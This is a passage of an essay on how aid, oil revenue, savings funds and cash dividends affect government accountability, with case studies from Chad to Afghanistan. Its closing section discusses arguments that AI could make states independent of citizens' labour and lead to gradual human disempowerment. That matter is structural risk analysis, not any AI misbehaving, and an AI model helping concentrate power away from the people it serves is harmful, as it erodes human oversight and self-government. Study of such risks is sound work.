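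The World Bank responded within days by suspending about $124 million in aid on 6 January 2006, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported, and freezing about $125 million in the London account. Chad then threatened to stop pumping oil. The companies stopped paying into the account for a time at the government's request, and the Bank let them. One person told the Bank's evaluators that the account had turned out to be very weak protection for the revenue.

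In July 2006 Chad and the World Bank agreed that Chad would spend 70 per cent of its whole budget on the priority sectors, and the Bank accepted the end of the savings fund. Chad spent about 58 per cent on those sectors in 2007. In 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early, and that September Chad paid the remaining $65.7 million, which released it from the agreement.

That sum was less than 4 per cent of the $1.8 billion that Chad received from oil that year. The Bank had the most leverage before the pipeline existed, when Chad could not sell its oil without help. High oil prices then brought in 17 times as much revenue as the Bank had projected for 2003–08, so a threat to withhold aid no longer mattered much.

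The evaluators blame the failure mainly on the government, which had never really wanted the rules, while the government blames the war. Rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008, and the International Crisis Group links their defeat in 2009 to the money Chad moved to the military. The evaluators think Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. But much of this money was wasted, for instance on new facilities that could not operate because nobody had budgeted for their running costs. Chad's ratings for corruption and the rule of law fell sharply between 2000 and 2007, while Africa's average improved slightly.

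### Two signatures in Liberia

Donors had more power over Liberia, which had no comparable income of its own. Its civil war ended in 2003, and audits in 2005 found widespread corruption, including under the new transitional government. According to *The story of UNMIL*, UN Peacekeeping's history of the UN mission there, the government accepted outside controls only when it realised that donors really might stop all aid. Under the resulting Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP), a Liberian manager and a foreign expert both had to approve major payments in key agencies.

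The foreign experts worked as financial controllers inside ministries and state companies, such as the port and the main airport. A controller signed for a purchase only if it was in the budget, an official had approved it and there was proof that the goods had arrived. Controllers in the state companies also switched wages from cash to bank payments, which made it harder for managers to take a cut or claim pay for workers who did not exist. *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) reports that government revenue rose by 37 per cent in the first year and attributes the rise to a new system of paying through banks.

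Liberia's rulers could have tried to undo this, as Chad's did. But Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who became president in January 2006, publicly supported the programme while promising to make it unnecessary within a reasonable time. Most of the people Cohen and colleagues interviewed considered her support the most important reason for its success. At a 2008 event, Liberia's finance minister also stressed the president's role and called GEMAP only one part of a wider set of reforms (Gilpin and Hsu 2008: *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"*). Her support and the other reforms make it hard to tell how much the second signature achieved by itself.

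The foreign controllers handed their signing powers to Liberians in late 2009. Six months later, Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that the new procedures had slipped, though that is a short test, and they were working for the American aid agency that had funded the activities they evaluated. They also report that a payment request could have every required document and still be fraudulent, and that nobody had gone to court for corruption. The port authority went through several controllers because of conflicts with its managing director.

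GEMAP did less for accountability to citizens. Few Liberians knew much about it, and many saw it as a loss of sovereignty. Officials had to satisfy a foreign accountant to spend money, but voters did not necessarily learn more about where the money went. This is close to Mkandawire's complaint that donors replace accountability with accounting, although Liberians had elected the president who chose to keep the system.

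### Ghana's citizen watchdog

Ghana gave citizens a formal role in monitoring oil revenue. A 2011 law created the independent Public Interest and Accountability Committee (PIAC), which publishes two reports a year on how much the government receives from oil and how it spends the money. Its members also inspect projects and hold public meetings. They cannot block a payment, so they depend on parliament, prosecutors or voters to act on what they find.

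In its report on 2025, PIAC (2026) listed $561.65 million in oil revenue that a subsidiary of the national oil company had not accounted for. Another $434.55 million meant for infrastructure was unused in a holding account. Local governments had received 0.43 per cent of the oil money in the budget, although the constitution entitled them to at least 5 per cent. But the government and other bodies had carried out only 32 per cent of the recommendations the committee had made since it was set up.

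In April 2025, the Parliament of Ghana's *Petroleum Revenue Management (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) directed the oil revenue in the budget towards infrastructure. The committee had long wanted the government to concentrate on fewer, more visible projects, but it warned that putting nearly all the money into one programme risked corruption.

The same amendment removed the provision that funded the committee from oil revenue, MyJoyOnline reported. The committee's approved budget for 2025 was 4.6 million cedis, about 21 per cent of what it had planned to spend and 41 per cent of its approved funding for 2024, according to PIAC. President John Mahama later reaffirmed the government's support for the committee (PIAC, 2025). The committee still published its critical report on 2025, but a government can more easily weaken an oversight body when it also sets that body's budget.

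### Timor-Leste's savings fund

A savings fund controls how quickly a government can spend a windfall, rather than what it buys. Timor-Leste, which became independent in 2002, set up a Petroleum Fund in 2005 to receive its oil and gas revenue. The government may transfer money from the fund only to the state budget, where parliament can debate it. The guideline for each year's transfer is:

sustainable income = 3 per cent × (money in the fund + present value of expected oil and gas revenue)

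If the fund earns 3 per cent a year above inflation, the government can withdraw that much every year indefinitely. But the limit is not binding, and IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* says only that it "guides" transfers. The government can take more if it explains to parliament why this serves the country's long-term interests. Enforcement therefore depends on parliament, where the majority usually supports the government and also wants to spend the money.

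The fund's annual reports show how quickly this limit gave way.

| Year | Sustainable income | Amount withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $396 million | $396 million |
| 2012 | $665 million | $1,495 million |
| 2016 | $545 million | $1,245 million |
| 2019 | $529 million | $969 million |

The fund still held $18.31 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency. That is more than nine times the annual output of the economy outside oil and gas, so the country has saved far more than most oil producers. But the fund received only $4.5 million in oil royalties and taxes in the first quarter of 2026, while the government transferred $200 million from it to the national budget.

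If large withdrawals continue, the fund will be empty by the end of the 2030s, according to the IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). A standard formula gives a rough idea of the spending this implies:

yearly withdrawal = fund × return ÷ (1 − (1 + return)^−years)

A fund of $18.3 billion earning 3 per cent above inflation could pay out about $1.6 billion a year in today's money for 14 years before running out. Three per cent of the fund is only $0.55 billion. Overspending lowers the sustainable amount in later years. The IMF projects sustainable income falling from 33 per cent of non-oil GDP in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2030.

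Timor-Leste's government now says it wants the fund to last longer. The Ministry of Finance's *Budget Strategy Statement for FY 2026* (2025) promises a shift away from growth driven by public spending, and the government did not increase withdrawals when it revised the 2026 budget. Scheiner (2026) is less hopeful, writing in *The Resource Curse in Timor-Leste* that the rules followed international best practice but the country has made little progress towards an economy that can survive without petroleum.

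Timor-Leste has done better at accountability than at saving. Prichard and colleagues found few democracies among countries that rely little on taxes, and Timor-Leste was one of them. The fund publishes its accounts, elected members of parliament approve the withdrawals, and voters have changed governments several times. The fund made the overspending public, though it did not create the democracy. Voters might prefer roads and pensions now to savings later, in which case an accountable government would break the limit because its citizens wanted it to.

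### Savings funds with a foreign trustee

The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia cannot easily overrule their savings rules, because the United States helps manage their largest funds. Both are small Pacific countries that the United States once administered. Under treaties called Compacts of Free Association, the United States gives them aid and controls military access to their waters and territory. From 2004 it reduced their yearly grants and paid more into trust funds, whose earnings were supposed to replace the grants after 2023. American appointees held most of the votes on the committee that ran each fund.

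This kept local politicians from spending the savings early, but it didn't ensure that there would be enough. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated a 41 per cent chance that Micronesia's fund would be unable to pay anything in at least one of its first ten years, and a 15 per cent chance for the Marshall Islands' fund. If a bad year in the stock market had stopped the payments, a government that depended on them for its schools and clinics would have had to close some.

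In 2024 the US Congress renewed the grants for another 20 years and approved more money for the funds, including $500 million for Micronesia. The Marshall Islands was to receive $700 million between 2024 and 2027, and its funds held about $1.3 billion by mid-2025, according to Santens in *The Marshall Islands Just Quietly Implemented the First National Universal Basic Income*. Santens campaigns for basic income, so has an interest in showing that the country can afford one.

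Once the United States has paid into a trust fund, a later administration can't take the money back as easily as it can cancel next year's grant. This advantage over ordinary aid became obvious during the cuts of 2025. But American officials, whom Marshallese voters cannot remove, help decide how the Marshall Islands uses its main source of savings.

### Paying citizens directly

Alaska has shared oil revenue with its residents the longest. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state can spend the fund's earnings, but not its principal. Since 1982 it has paid every eligible resident an equal yearly dividend from some of those earnings, and for decades a formula in ordinary state law set the amount. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, hoped that residents with a personal stake in the fund would stop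 politicians from raiding it.

By 2016, low oil prices had left Alaska with a multibillion-dollar deficit, and legislators could not agree on how to close it. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends that year, so residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly twice that. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the fund to make nearly $1.4 billion available whatever the governor did (Bohrer 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*).

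The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), so the dividend has to compete for money every year like any other state programme, unless Alaskans amend the constitution. One of the plaintiffs' complaints, reported in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, was that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required them to pay. The fund's principal, which the constitution protects, survived the deficit intact, but the dividend depended on an ordinary law, and politicians have usually paid less than the old formula would have given. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

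Iran began paying almost its whole population in December 2010. The government had long sold fuel and electricity far below their market value. A new law let it raise these prices sharply and give households about half of the extra revenue. Each person received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments were meant more to compensate people for lost subsidies than to give them a share of oil revenue, and no independent body protected them.

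Iran's government paid out more than the price rises brought in, borrowed to cover part of the gap, and cut the payment's real value by leaving it at 455,000 rials while inflation soared. At 30 per cent inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in less than three years. Cutting a payment this way gives people no single decision to oppose, unlike the public veto an American governor has to sign to halve a dividend.

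The newest scheme is in the Marshall Islands, where the government began paying residents a universal income called Enra in November 2025. Each resident is meant to receive about $800 a year in four instalments, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*, and the American-financed trust fund covers most of the cost. As the title suggests, one aim is to discourage emigration.

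The first payment was $201.92, and 33,119 people had enrolled by the end of September 2025, according to the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enrā week in RMI*. The number of recipients then grew to over 41,000, but the trust fund still provided $6.6 million a quarter, or only about $160 each. The World Bank added $1.6 million for the May 2026 payment, which brought it back to about $200, according to the Journal's *Enra bump up*. The government has proposed a budget of $32.5 million for the next financial year to keep payments at that level.

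Within a year, the payment had fallen by a fifth and recovered only with help from another donor. In December 2025, the IMF (2025) listed further tax reform and replacing the scheme among the government's priorities. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, considers it unclear whether the country can afford universal payments in the long term.

### Less poverty, but more accountability?

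Cash payments reduce poverty, at least while they keep their value. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that the dividend lifted between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty in a typical year. In Iran, the World Bank estimates that the share of people living on less than $5.50 a day fell from 13.1 per cent in 2009 to 8.1 per cent in 2013, and thinks the payments were probably the reason. Poverty began to rise again in 2014, after inflation had eroded much of the payments' value.

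The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found that Iran's payments did not cause a general fall in work, even though they were initially worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income. It is too early for similar results from the Marshall Islands. The Marianas Business Journal describes crowded shops and restaurants after each payment, which shows that people spent the money but not whether they are healthier or less likely to emigrate.

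None of this evidence measures accountability. Measuring it would require finding out whether people who receive payments learn more about public money and whether they punish politicians who misuse it. Nobody has randomly assigned national dividends to countries, and only a few places have tried one.

Alaskans seem to watch their dividend. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full payment, while Walker dropped out shortly before the vote. But Dunleavy could not persuade legislators to pay the full amount in most years. People who defend the dividend also do not necessarily watch the rest of the budget. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, so a resident's most direct connection with the state's finances is a cheque. Voters may judge politicians more by the size of that cheque than by how well they run the schools.

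Iran shows that payments can coexist with harsh repression. In November 2019 the government raised fuel prices again and promised new payments to most households. Protests broke out across the country, and security forces killed more than 300 people, according to Amnesty International. As the theory of fiscal bargaining predicts, Iranians noticed what they were losing and organised against it, but they had no way to remove the leaders responsible.

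Payments could also make it harder to remove a bad government. Voters in the Philippines credited their mayors for a donor's project, and a cheque is easier to notice than most projects. The Marshall Islands is due to hold its next general election in 2027. If the government does well in that election, it will be hard to tell whether voters approve of its work or are thanking it for American money.

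### Paying money out and taxing part of it back

Alaska pays its residents without taxing their incomes, so they receive public money but have little of their own money at stake. To give citizens more of a stake, Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development proposed in *Oil to Cash* (2011) that a government pay oil revenue to all citizens in equal, regular amounts, then tax part of it back to fund public services. Shantayanan Devarajan and colleagues made a similar proposal the same year in *Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies*.

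A government that receives $100 of oil revenue per person and needs $40 for services could keep $40 and pay out $60, or it could pay out $100 and then collect $40 in tax. The government and its citizens end up with the same amounts either way. But in the second case, people find out how much the oil brought in and have to give up money that was already theirs. Supporters of the second approach expect people to ask more questions about how the government spends the tax money.

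The best evidence for this comes from experiments that did not involve oil dividends. In the coin games, people became somewhat more demanding when a tax took money they had earned, and Kananga's property tax campaign drew more residents into politics. These results suggest that the idea could work, but that its effect might be small. A government that paid everyone a dividend would also have to register them, as Kananga's officials did, which could help it tax their other income later.

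It would also depend on how the government collected the tax. The cheapest method is to deduct $40 before sending the payment, but then people see only a $60 transfer. Collecting the $40 separately would make the tax visible, but the government would have to collect millions of small sums from people who may already have spent the money.

Even a visible tax would not give citizens the bargaining power of the merchants who could move their wealth to Amsterdam, because the oil money reaches the government first. If people refused to pay the tax, the government could keep their next dividend. Paying citizens a dividend and then taxing it might make them more attentive and better organised, but they would still have nothing the ruler needs.

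This is also why a ruler is unlikely to adopt the proposal willingly. In the earlier worked example, a ruler with outside income of 60 concedes no accountability and controls 100. If the ruler pays the 60 to citizens and taxes the payments at 50 per cent, tax potential rises from 100 to 130 and outside income falls to zero. The ruler's best choice is then to concede accountability of 0.6, which leaves the ruler in control of about 64. Even a tax of 100 per cent on the payments would leave the ruler with only about 78.

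Somebody else therefore has to impose the arrangement, or a country has to adopt it before the money arrives and anyone relies on it. For this reason, Moss saw countries with new oil discoveries as good candidates. But Chad wrote its law before the oil began to flow, and kept it for only two years afterwards. A dividend might last longer than Chad's spending rules, provided people could vote against a government that stopped it, because millions would notice the loss.

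## Botswana, Taiwan, Cabo Verde, Somaliland and Afghanistan compared

Botswana, Taiwan, Cabo Verde and Afghanistan all relied heavily on aid for years but ended up with very different governments. Somaliland, a breakaway part of Somalia, received almost no aid in its first decade. Comparing the five may show which conditions mattered, something averages across a hundred countries hide.

### Botswana: from British grants to diamonds

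When Botswana became independent in 1966, British aid covered nearly half of its budget, according to The Boar (2026), a student newspaper. Much of the rest came from customs duties and local taxes. The country had 22 university graduates and 12 kilometres of paved road.

Most of the British money was budget support. Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament, lists a grant of up to £3.73 million for the budget in 1969–70 and another of up to £1.17 million for development. Both were part of a three-year offer Britain had announced in 1966, so Botswana's ministers could plan ahead but also knew when it would end.

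Aid dominated Botswana's budget until diamond mining took off in the 1970s, according to the World Bank's *Botswana’s Success*. The IMF's *Management of Botswana Diamond Revenues* (2024) puts diamonds' current share of government revenue at about a third. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence, even though it exchanged one outside income for another, which should lead to autocracy according to the theory of the rentier state. The same party won every election until 2024, when voters removed it during a slump in the diamond trade, so for 58 years nobody could be sure that a losing government would leave.

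Some checks on Botswana's rulers were older than the aid. Tswana communities had long settled public matters in the kgotla, a meeting where, according to BusinessDay, people talk for hours until they find a solution. Nordås, Sekgoma and Somolekae, who evaluated Botswana's planning system for the Norwegian government, trace its history to the colonial period. After independence, the finance ministry also ran development planning, and donors had to fit their projects into the national plan. In Mali, by contrast, most donors set up their own project units.

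An LSE blog post also credits good leadership, especially by the first president, Seretse Khama. The diamonds lay in his clan's territory, but his government treated them as national property. Another leader might have kept them for the clan, and the terms of British aid would not have prevented it.

### Taiwan: aid without elections

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party lost mainland China to the communists in 1949 and ruled Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Bizhan's *Continuity, Aid and Revival* says the United States used its aid to press for economic reforms but avoided using it to make Taiwan democratic. Chiang therefore faced no effective pressure from voters or donors to share power during the years of aid.

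American economic aid to Taiwan was about 13 per cent of national income in 1951 and about 2 per cent in 1965, when it ended. Grants to the budget covered 16 per cent of government spending on average, and 28 per cent in 1960. Taxes and state monopolies supplied most of the rest. One purpose of the grants was to spare the government from raising taxes, selling bonds or printing money. Donors do not usually want aid to replace taxes in this way. Yet tax revenue was about the same share of national income in 1964 (13.9 per cent) as in 1951 (13.5 per cent). Taiwan replaced the aid mainly through economic growth, because taxing a similar share of a larger economy brought in more money.

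Bizhan attributes Taiwan's success partly to the state it inherited. Japan, which had ruled the island since 1895, left behind a disciplined bureaucracy, land surveys and an extensive police force. Most American economic aid went through semi-autonomous bodies outside the budget, mainly to protect it from the army's demands for money. These bodies paid higher wages than the provincial government, as donors' projects later did in Kenya, but they worked towards the government's own priorities and don't seem to have weakened it.

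The Nationalists had reasons to please the public even without elections. They blamed inflation and concentrated landownership for their defeat on the mainland, and the communists were only 100 miles away. Their land reform gave land or lower rents to nearly three-quarters of rural families. The government was responsive but not accountable, because the Taiwanese had no way to remove it.

In 1960 Taiwan and the United States agreed on reforms aimed at self-sustaining growth within five years, and the aid ended roughly on that schedule. But martial law lasted another 22 years, and Taiwan did not elect its president directly until 1996. The end of aid is therefore a poor explanation for democracy, since the government had funded itself mainly through taxes for three decades without holding such an election. By 1996 the Taiwanese were also much richer, and a determined opposition had formed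 despite the police.

The United States had far less success with aid to South Vietnam. Gray (2014), in *South Korea and Taiwan’s institutional capacity helped U.S. aid to be used*, attributes the difference to the legacies of Japanese and French colonial rule. That probably mattered, but South Vietnam, unlike Taiwan, was also fighting a war on its own territory.

### Cabo Verde: aid and changes of government

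Cabo Verde is an island country off West Africa with about half a million people. Aid equalled roughly a third of its national income around 1990, when it was still a one-party state. The ruling party, the PAICV, lost the first multiparty election in 1991 and returned to power in 2001, when its candidate won the presidency by 12 votes, as the Africa Research Institute recounts. Power changed hands again in 2016, and voters elected a new government in May 2026.

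Freedom House's *Cabo Verde* gives the country 38 points out of 40 for political rights. Hudson (2023) reports that it ranks first in Africa for representation and has for decades been more democratic than countries in a similar economic position. Cabo Verde is the clearest counterexample to the idea that citizens can't hold an aid-funded government to account.

Donors did not achieve this by keeping money away from politicians. In the first quarter of 2026, the central government received 98 per cent of the aid directly, according to Lusa (2026), although about a third of all aid was in goods. The government also collects taxes worth around a fifth of GDP. Sarmento and Silva's *Cape Verde* describes an economy that depends on tourism, state jobs and remittances as well as aid.

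Remittances may help explain why Cabo Verde's rulers leave office when they lose elections. Emigrants can vote, and in presidential elections their votes can count for up to a fifth of the number cast at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cabo Verde*. The government has little power to tax or threaten voters abroad. Families who receive money from emigrants also need politicians' favours less, though politicians can still win their loyalty with state jobs.

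Aid and democracy are linked in Cabo Verde partly because democracy has also brought in aid. In 2005 the country became the second in Africa to win a grant from the Millennium Challenge Account, an American programme that selects countries partly for how well they are governed. *Cabo Verde and the MCA foreign aid programme* (2020) describes how the country campaigned aggressively for the money, which came without conditions on policy, and later won one of the programme's few second grants.

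### Somaliland: a bargain with eight traders

Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991, but for more than three decades no other country recognised it, so it could not borrow from the IMF or receive normal government aid. Eubank (2012) argues in *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* that this forced its government to depend on local taxes, which gave people outside the government enough leverage to demand representative institutions. Of the five countries, Somaliland has the closest equivalent to the bargaining between rulers and merchants in early modern Europe.

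In 1992 militias were fighting over the port of Berbera and the right to tax its trade. The following year, a clan conference chose Mohamed Ibrahim Egal as Somaliland's president. *When less was more* (Phillips 2016) reports that he borrowed about $6 million from eight traders and used it to disband militias, start an army and secure the port. In return, he gave the traders generous tax exemptions. Both sides had reason to keep the bargain, because the traders needed a safe port and Egal needed their money.

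However, the traders won privileges for themselves rather than a say for everyone, and six of the eight came from Egal's own clan. Somalilanders gained a wider say through the clan conferences, which local people mostly paid for. At Borama in 1993, the hosts had to house and feed about 2,000 participants for five months, and Phillips thinks this discouraged delegates from wasting time. One foreign-sponsored conference for the rest of Somalia lasted more than two years, until the Kenyan authorities held a farewell party to hint that the delegates should go home.

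Somaliland later introduced multiparty elections, and voters removed sitting presidents in 2010 and 2024. Somalia's government depended on foreigners for about 70 per cent of its budget in the early 2010s and remained at war.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because aid was not the only difference between Somaliland and Somalia. The Somali National Movement won a fairly clear victory in the north, while many factions fought over the south. Northern wealth was mostly livestock, which was harder for armed men to seize than farmland or city property. Oxfam's *Somaliland v Somalia* reports another explanation from Phillips's interviews, that three of Somaliland's four presidents had attended the same small secondary school, where pupils from all clans learned leadership and critical thinking. Isolation also did not bring peace immediately, since Somaliland had another civil war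 from 1994 to 1996.

Somaliland also had some outside income. Its emigrants, whom it could not tax, paid for much of the rebellion and the peace process. But unlike oil revenue, their money came with conditions. The rebels never controlled it themselves, because they relied on wealthy financiers in Ethiopia to pass it on.

Others doubt that the result counts as accountability. *Somaliland’s authoritarian turn*, which draws on 110 interviews, argues that a few firms with ties to neighbouring Djibouti captured the state. Business taxes are even lower than in Somalia because companies threaten to leave. The paper also describes interference and intimidation in every election since 2002, and the detention of at least seven candidates in 2021. Parliamentary elections took place only in 2005 and 2021. Donors began sending more aid in 2013, much of it for security, which strengthened the government's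 ability to repress.

Bates and Lien's model predicts low taxes for businesses that can leave, so such taxes count against Eubank's conclusion about accountability more than against the idea that Egal had to bargain. People outside the bargain got much less from it. Many residents of the east, who mostly belong to other clans, reject Somaliland's independence, and in 2023 their militias drove its army out of the town of Las Anod.

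Eubank warned against applying the findings to the rest of Africa without more evidence. Asongu (2014), in *Taxation, foreign aid and political governance*, tested Eubank's hypothesis on 53 African countries between 1996 and 2010 and called it invalid for Africa as a whole. A version published the next year, *On Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid*, covers the same number of countries over the same years but concludes that the evidence "broadly confirms" the hypothesis. Because the two versions reach opposite conclusions, neither adds much to the case for or against Eubank.

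### Afghanistan: a government that donors paid for

From 2002 to mid-2021, the US Congress provided about $144.7 billion for rebuilding Afghanistan, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US agency that audited the spending. About 60 per cent of the money went to security, according to Defense One (2025). Civilian aid from all donors averaged about 40 per cent of national income between 2001 and 2012, by Bizhan's figures. The government's own revenue in 2003 was only 4 per cent of GDP. In the government's last years, donors still paid for about three-quarters of public spending.

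Much of this money never reached the Afghan state. Between 2001 and 2009, donors spent 82 per cent of their aid outside the government's systems. In 2002 they gave $20 million towards the pay of 260,000 civil servants and $1.8 billion to United Nations agencies and NGOs.

Hamid Karzai, president until 2014, still had senior posts and state resources to offer regional strongmen in return for their support, although keeping aid out of the budget should have left him with less to hand out. The United States also worked with powerbrokers whom SIGAR describes as corrupt and abusive, and their behaviour helped the Taliban's insurgency. American officials overlooked corruption because they put security and political goals first, according to RFE/RL's account of SIGAR's findings.

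Afghans could vote, but fraud marred one election after another, and only about 10 per cent of voters took part in the last one, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022). Karzai's successor, Ashraf Ghani, governed through a small circle of loyalists. This pattern fits the theory of fiscal bargaining, although SIGAR was not testing it. A president could lose most of the public's support and still fund the government, because the money came from abroad.

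Foreign money did not make the government popular either. Donors expected schools and clinics to win support for it, but the Taliban also benefited from these services and sometimes took credit for them.

American troops and spending began to decline around 2011, which exposed "how dependent and vulnerable the Afghan government remains", according to a SIGAR report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The government never really prepared to manage without them. Of six causes of the collapse, SIGAR lists first that Afghan leaders did not believe the United States would leave, because American officials had contradicted one another about it for years. In 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, after excluding the Afghan government from the talks. By August 2021 President Ghani had fled, and an army that had received nearly $90 billion in American aid had collapsed.

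Aid may not have decided the outcome in Afghanistan. Several former American officials told SIGAR that success was perhaps never possible, though people who ran a failed policy have a motive for thinking so. The Afghan government was also fighting a civil war against an enemy that had refuge in Pakistan.

Afghanistan since the Taliban takeover shows that taxes alone don't necessarily produce accountability. SIGAR (2025) reports that donors provided another $10.72 billion to help the Afghan people between the takeover and 2025, when the United States cancelled most of its aid. But the Taliban fund their administration largely through taxes and customs duties, and they hold no elections. Like the ruler with better-equipped police in the worked example, they can collect money without conceding much in return.

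### Which conditions mattered?

The table compares the five on conditions that might explain the differences.

| Country | Institutions before the aid | Expected end to aid | Main form of aid | Donor's strategic interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | Community assemblies, small colonial administration | Yes, fixed three-year offer | Budget support | Low |
| Taiwan | Strong bureaucracy, no democracy | Yes, five-year goal from 1960 | Military aid, and economic aid mostly outside the budget | High |
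| Cabo Verde | One-party state until 1991 | No | Mostly through central government | Fairly low |
| Somaliland | Clan councils, trading networks | Not applicable | Almost none before 2001 | Low |
| Afghanistan | Weak ministries, powerful strongmen | Dates announced but not believed | Mostly outside the budget | High |

Of the factors compared, the donor's strategic interest best matches the differences in accountability among the five cases. Taiwan and Afghanistan mattered most to the United States, and neither had an accountable government while the aid lasted. This agrees with Bermeo's finding about strategically important countries. But both governments also faced armed enemies, which gave them a reason, or at least an excuse, to concentrate power.

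Prior institutions affected both how well governments used aid and how accountable they were. Taiwan's bureaucracy helped it to use aid well and later to manage without it, but also made the dictatorship more effective. Community assemblies in Botswana and clan councils in Somaliland did more for accountability, since leaders there had to persuade people who could refuse. Cabo Verde had neither a strong bureaucracy nor a long history of such assemblies, but still became a democracy. If aid simply strengthened existing regimes, as Dutta and colleagues suggest, it should have kept Cabo Verde's one-party state in power.

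Botswana, Cabo Verde and Afghanistan do not fit the theory that budget support is the most harmful form of aid. Botswana received mostly budget support, and Cabo Verde's donors give mainly to the central government. Afghanistan's donors bypassed the state and ended up with a government that could not fund itself. One explanation is that parliament can examine aid in the budget, while aid outside it draws staff and authority away from the state. Another is that donors put money in the budget only where they already trust the government.

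An expected end date for aid seems to have helped governments plan but did little for accountability. Taiwan prepared for the end of aid under martial law, and Cabo Verde became democratic without expecting its aid to end. In Afghanistan, an end date made little difference because the government expected the United States to change its plans again.

### What five cases cannot prove

Comparing five countries can disprove a universal rule, but it cannot establish what caused the differences between them. If each of the four conditions in the table were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, of which these countries cover at most five. No two countries differ in only one condition, and they also differ in size, wealth, neighbours and leaders.

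The five cases are not a random sample either. Botswana and Taiwan are famous because they succeeded, and Afghanistan because it failed, so anyone who compares them is likely to find some condition that separates the successes from the failures. A fairer test would include countries with the same conditions but the opposite outcome. Bizhan suggests looking for states that inherited a capable bureaucracy and still failed, and states that began with patronage and became effective despite heavy aid.

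Hindsight also affects how we describe the conditions. If Cabo Verde had become a dictatorship, we might blame its years of one-party rule. If Botswana had broken up, we might describe its chiefs as rivals to the state instead of a check on it.

Even the amounts of aid are hard to compare, because Botswana's figure is a share of the budget and the main figures for the other three aid recipients are shares of national income. We also cannot know how each country would have developed with a different amount. Without British grants, Botswana might have been unable to pay its officials until diamond revenue became significant. With normal aid, Egal might have ignored the traders, or he might have ended the militias' war two years sooner.

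## Would governments funded by AI resemble aid-dependent states?

A government funded by aid or oil can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs people to run its ministries, fight its wars and keep the economy going. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove that need too.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect companies to replace their staff with AI, first by hiring fewer juniors and eventually by dismissing managers. Income would then go mainly to whoever owns the AI and the chips, data centres and electricity it needs. Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes workers gains when it educates them, but if AI does the work, the government can neglect schools without losing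 revenue. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system deliberately seizing power. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has little reason to keep representing them. AI could also give that state more influence over what people believe and make it harder for them to organise.

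These arguments overlap with the theory of fiscal bargaining, but they add that a ruler can have a financial reason to provide public services without having to give anyone a say in government. For example, a ruler might build schools because educated workers pay more tax. People could therefore lose their public services, their influence over government, or both because of AI.

### Income without a say

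The Gulf monarchies, which are rentier states, have spent heavily on their citizens since well before Beblawi described them in the 1980s. Writers on AI sometimes assume that the citizens of rentier states are all poor. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are poor, but the claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

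Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had a little over $8,000 per person in income from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and otherwise keep the money for a small circle.

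Neither country's citizens could remove their ruler. A government funded by AI might likewise pay everyone a good income for decades, and no one could tell from living standards that people had lost the power to object if the payments stopped.

### How AI could change the bargain

Aid mostly adds to a government's outside income. AI could also add to it, while reducing people's earnings and therefore the tax they can pay. In the earlier worked example, the level of accountability that is best for the ruler is 0.6 − A/T, where A is outside income and T is the country's tax potential. The table applies this formula to several possible effects of AI.

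| What AI does | Outside income (A) | Tax potential (T) | Share of T the ruler can take by force | Accountability the ruler chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 100 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Brings the government revenue | 30 | 100 | 40% | 0.3 |
| Brings revenue and lowers earnings | 30 | 60 | 40% | 0.1 |
| Does both and strengthens the police | 30 | 60 | 60% | 0 |
| Brings revenue and raises earnings | 30 | 150 | 40% | 0.4 |
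| Lowers earnings but brings no revenue | 0 | 60 | 40% | 0.6 |

With outside income of 30, a fall in tax potential from 100 to 60 cuts accountability from 0.3 to 0.1. If tax potential stayed at 100, aid would have to reach 50 to reduce accountability as much. But if AI also makes people richer, governments still have reason to bargain with them for taxes.

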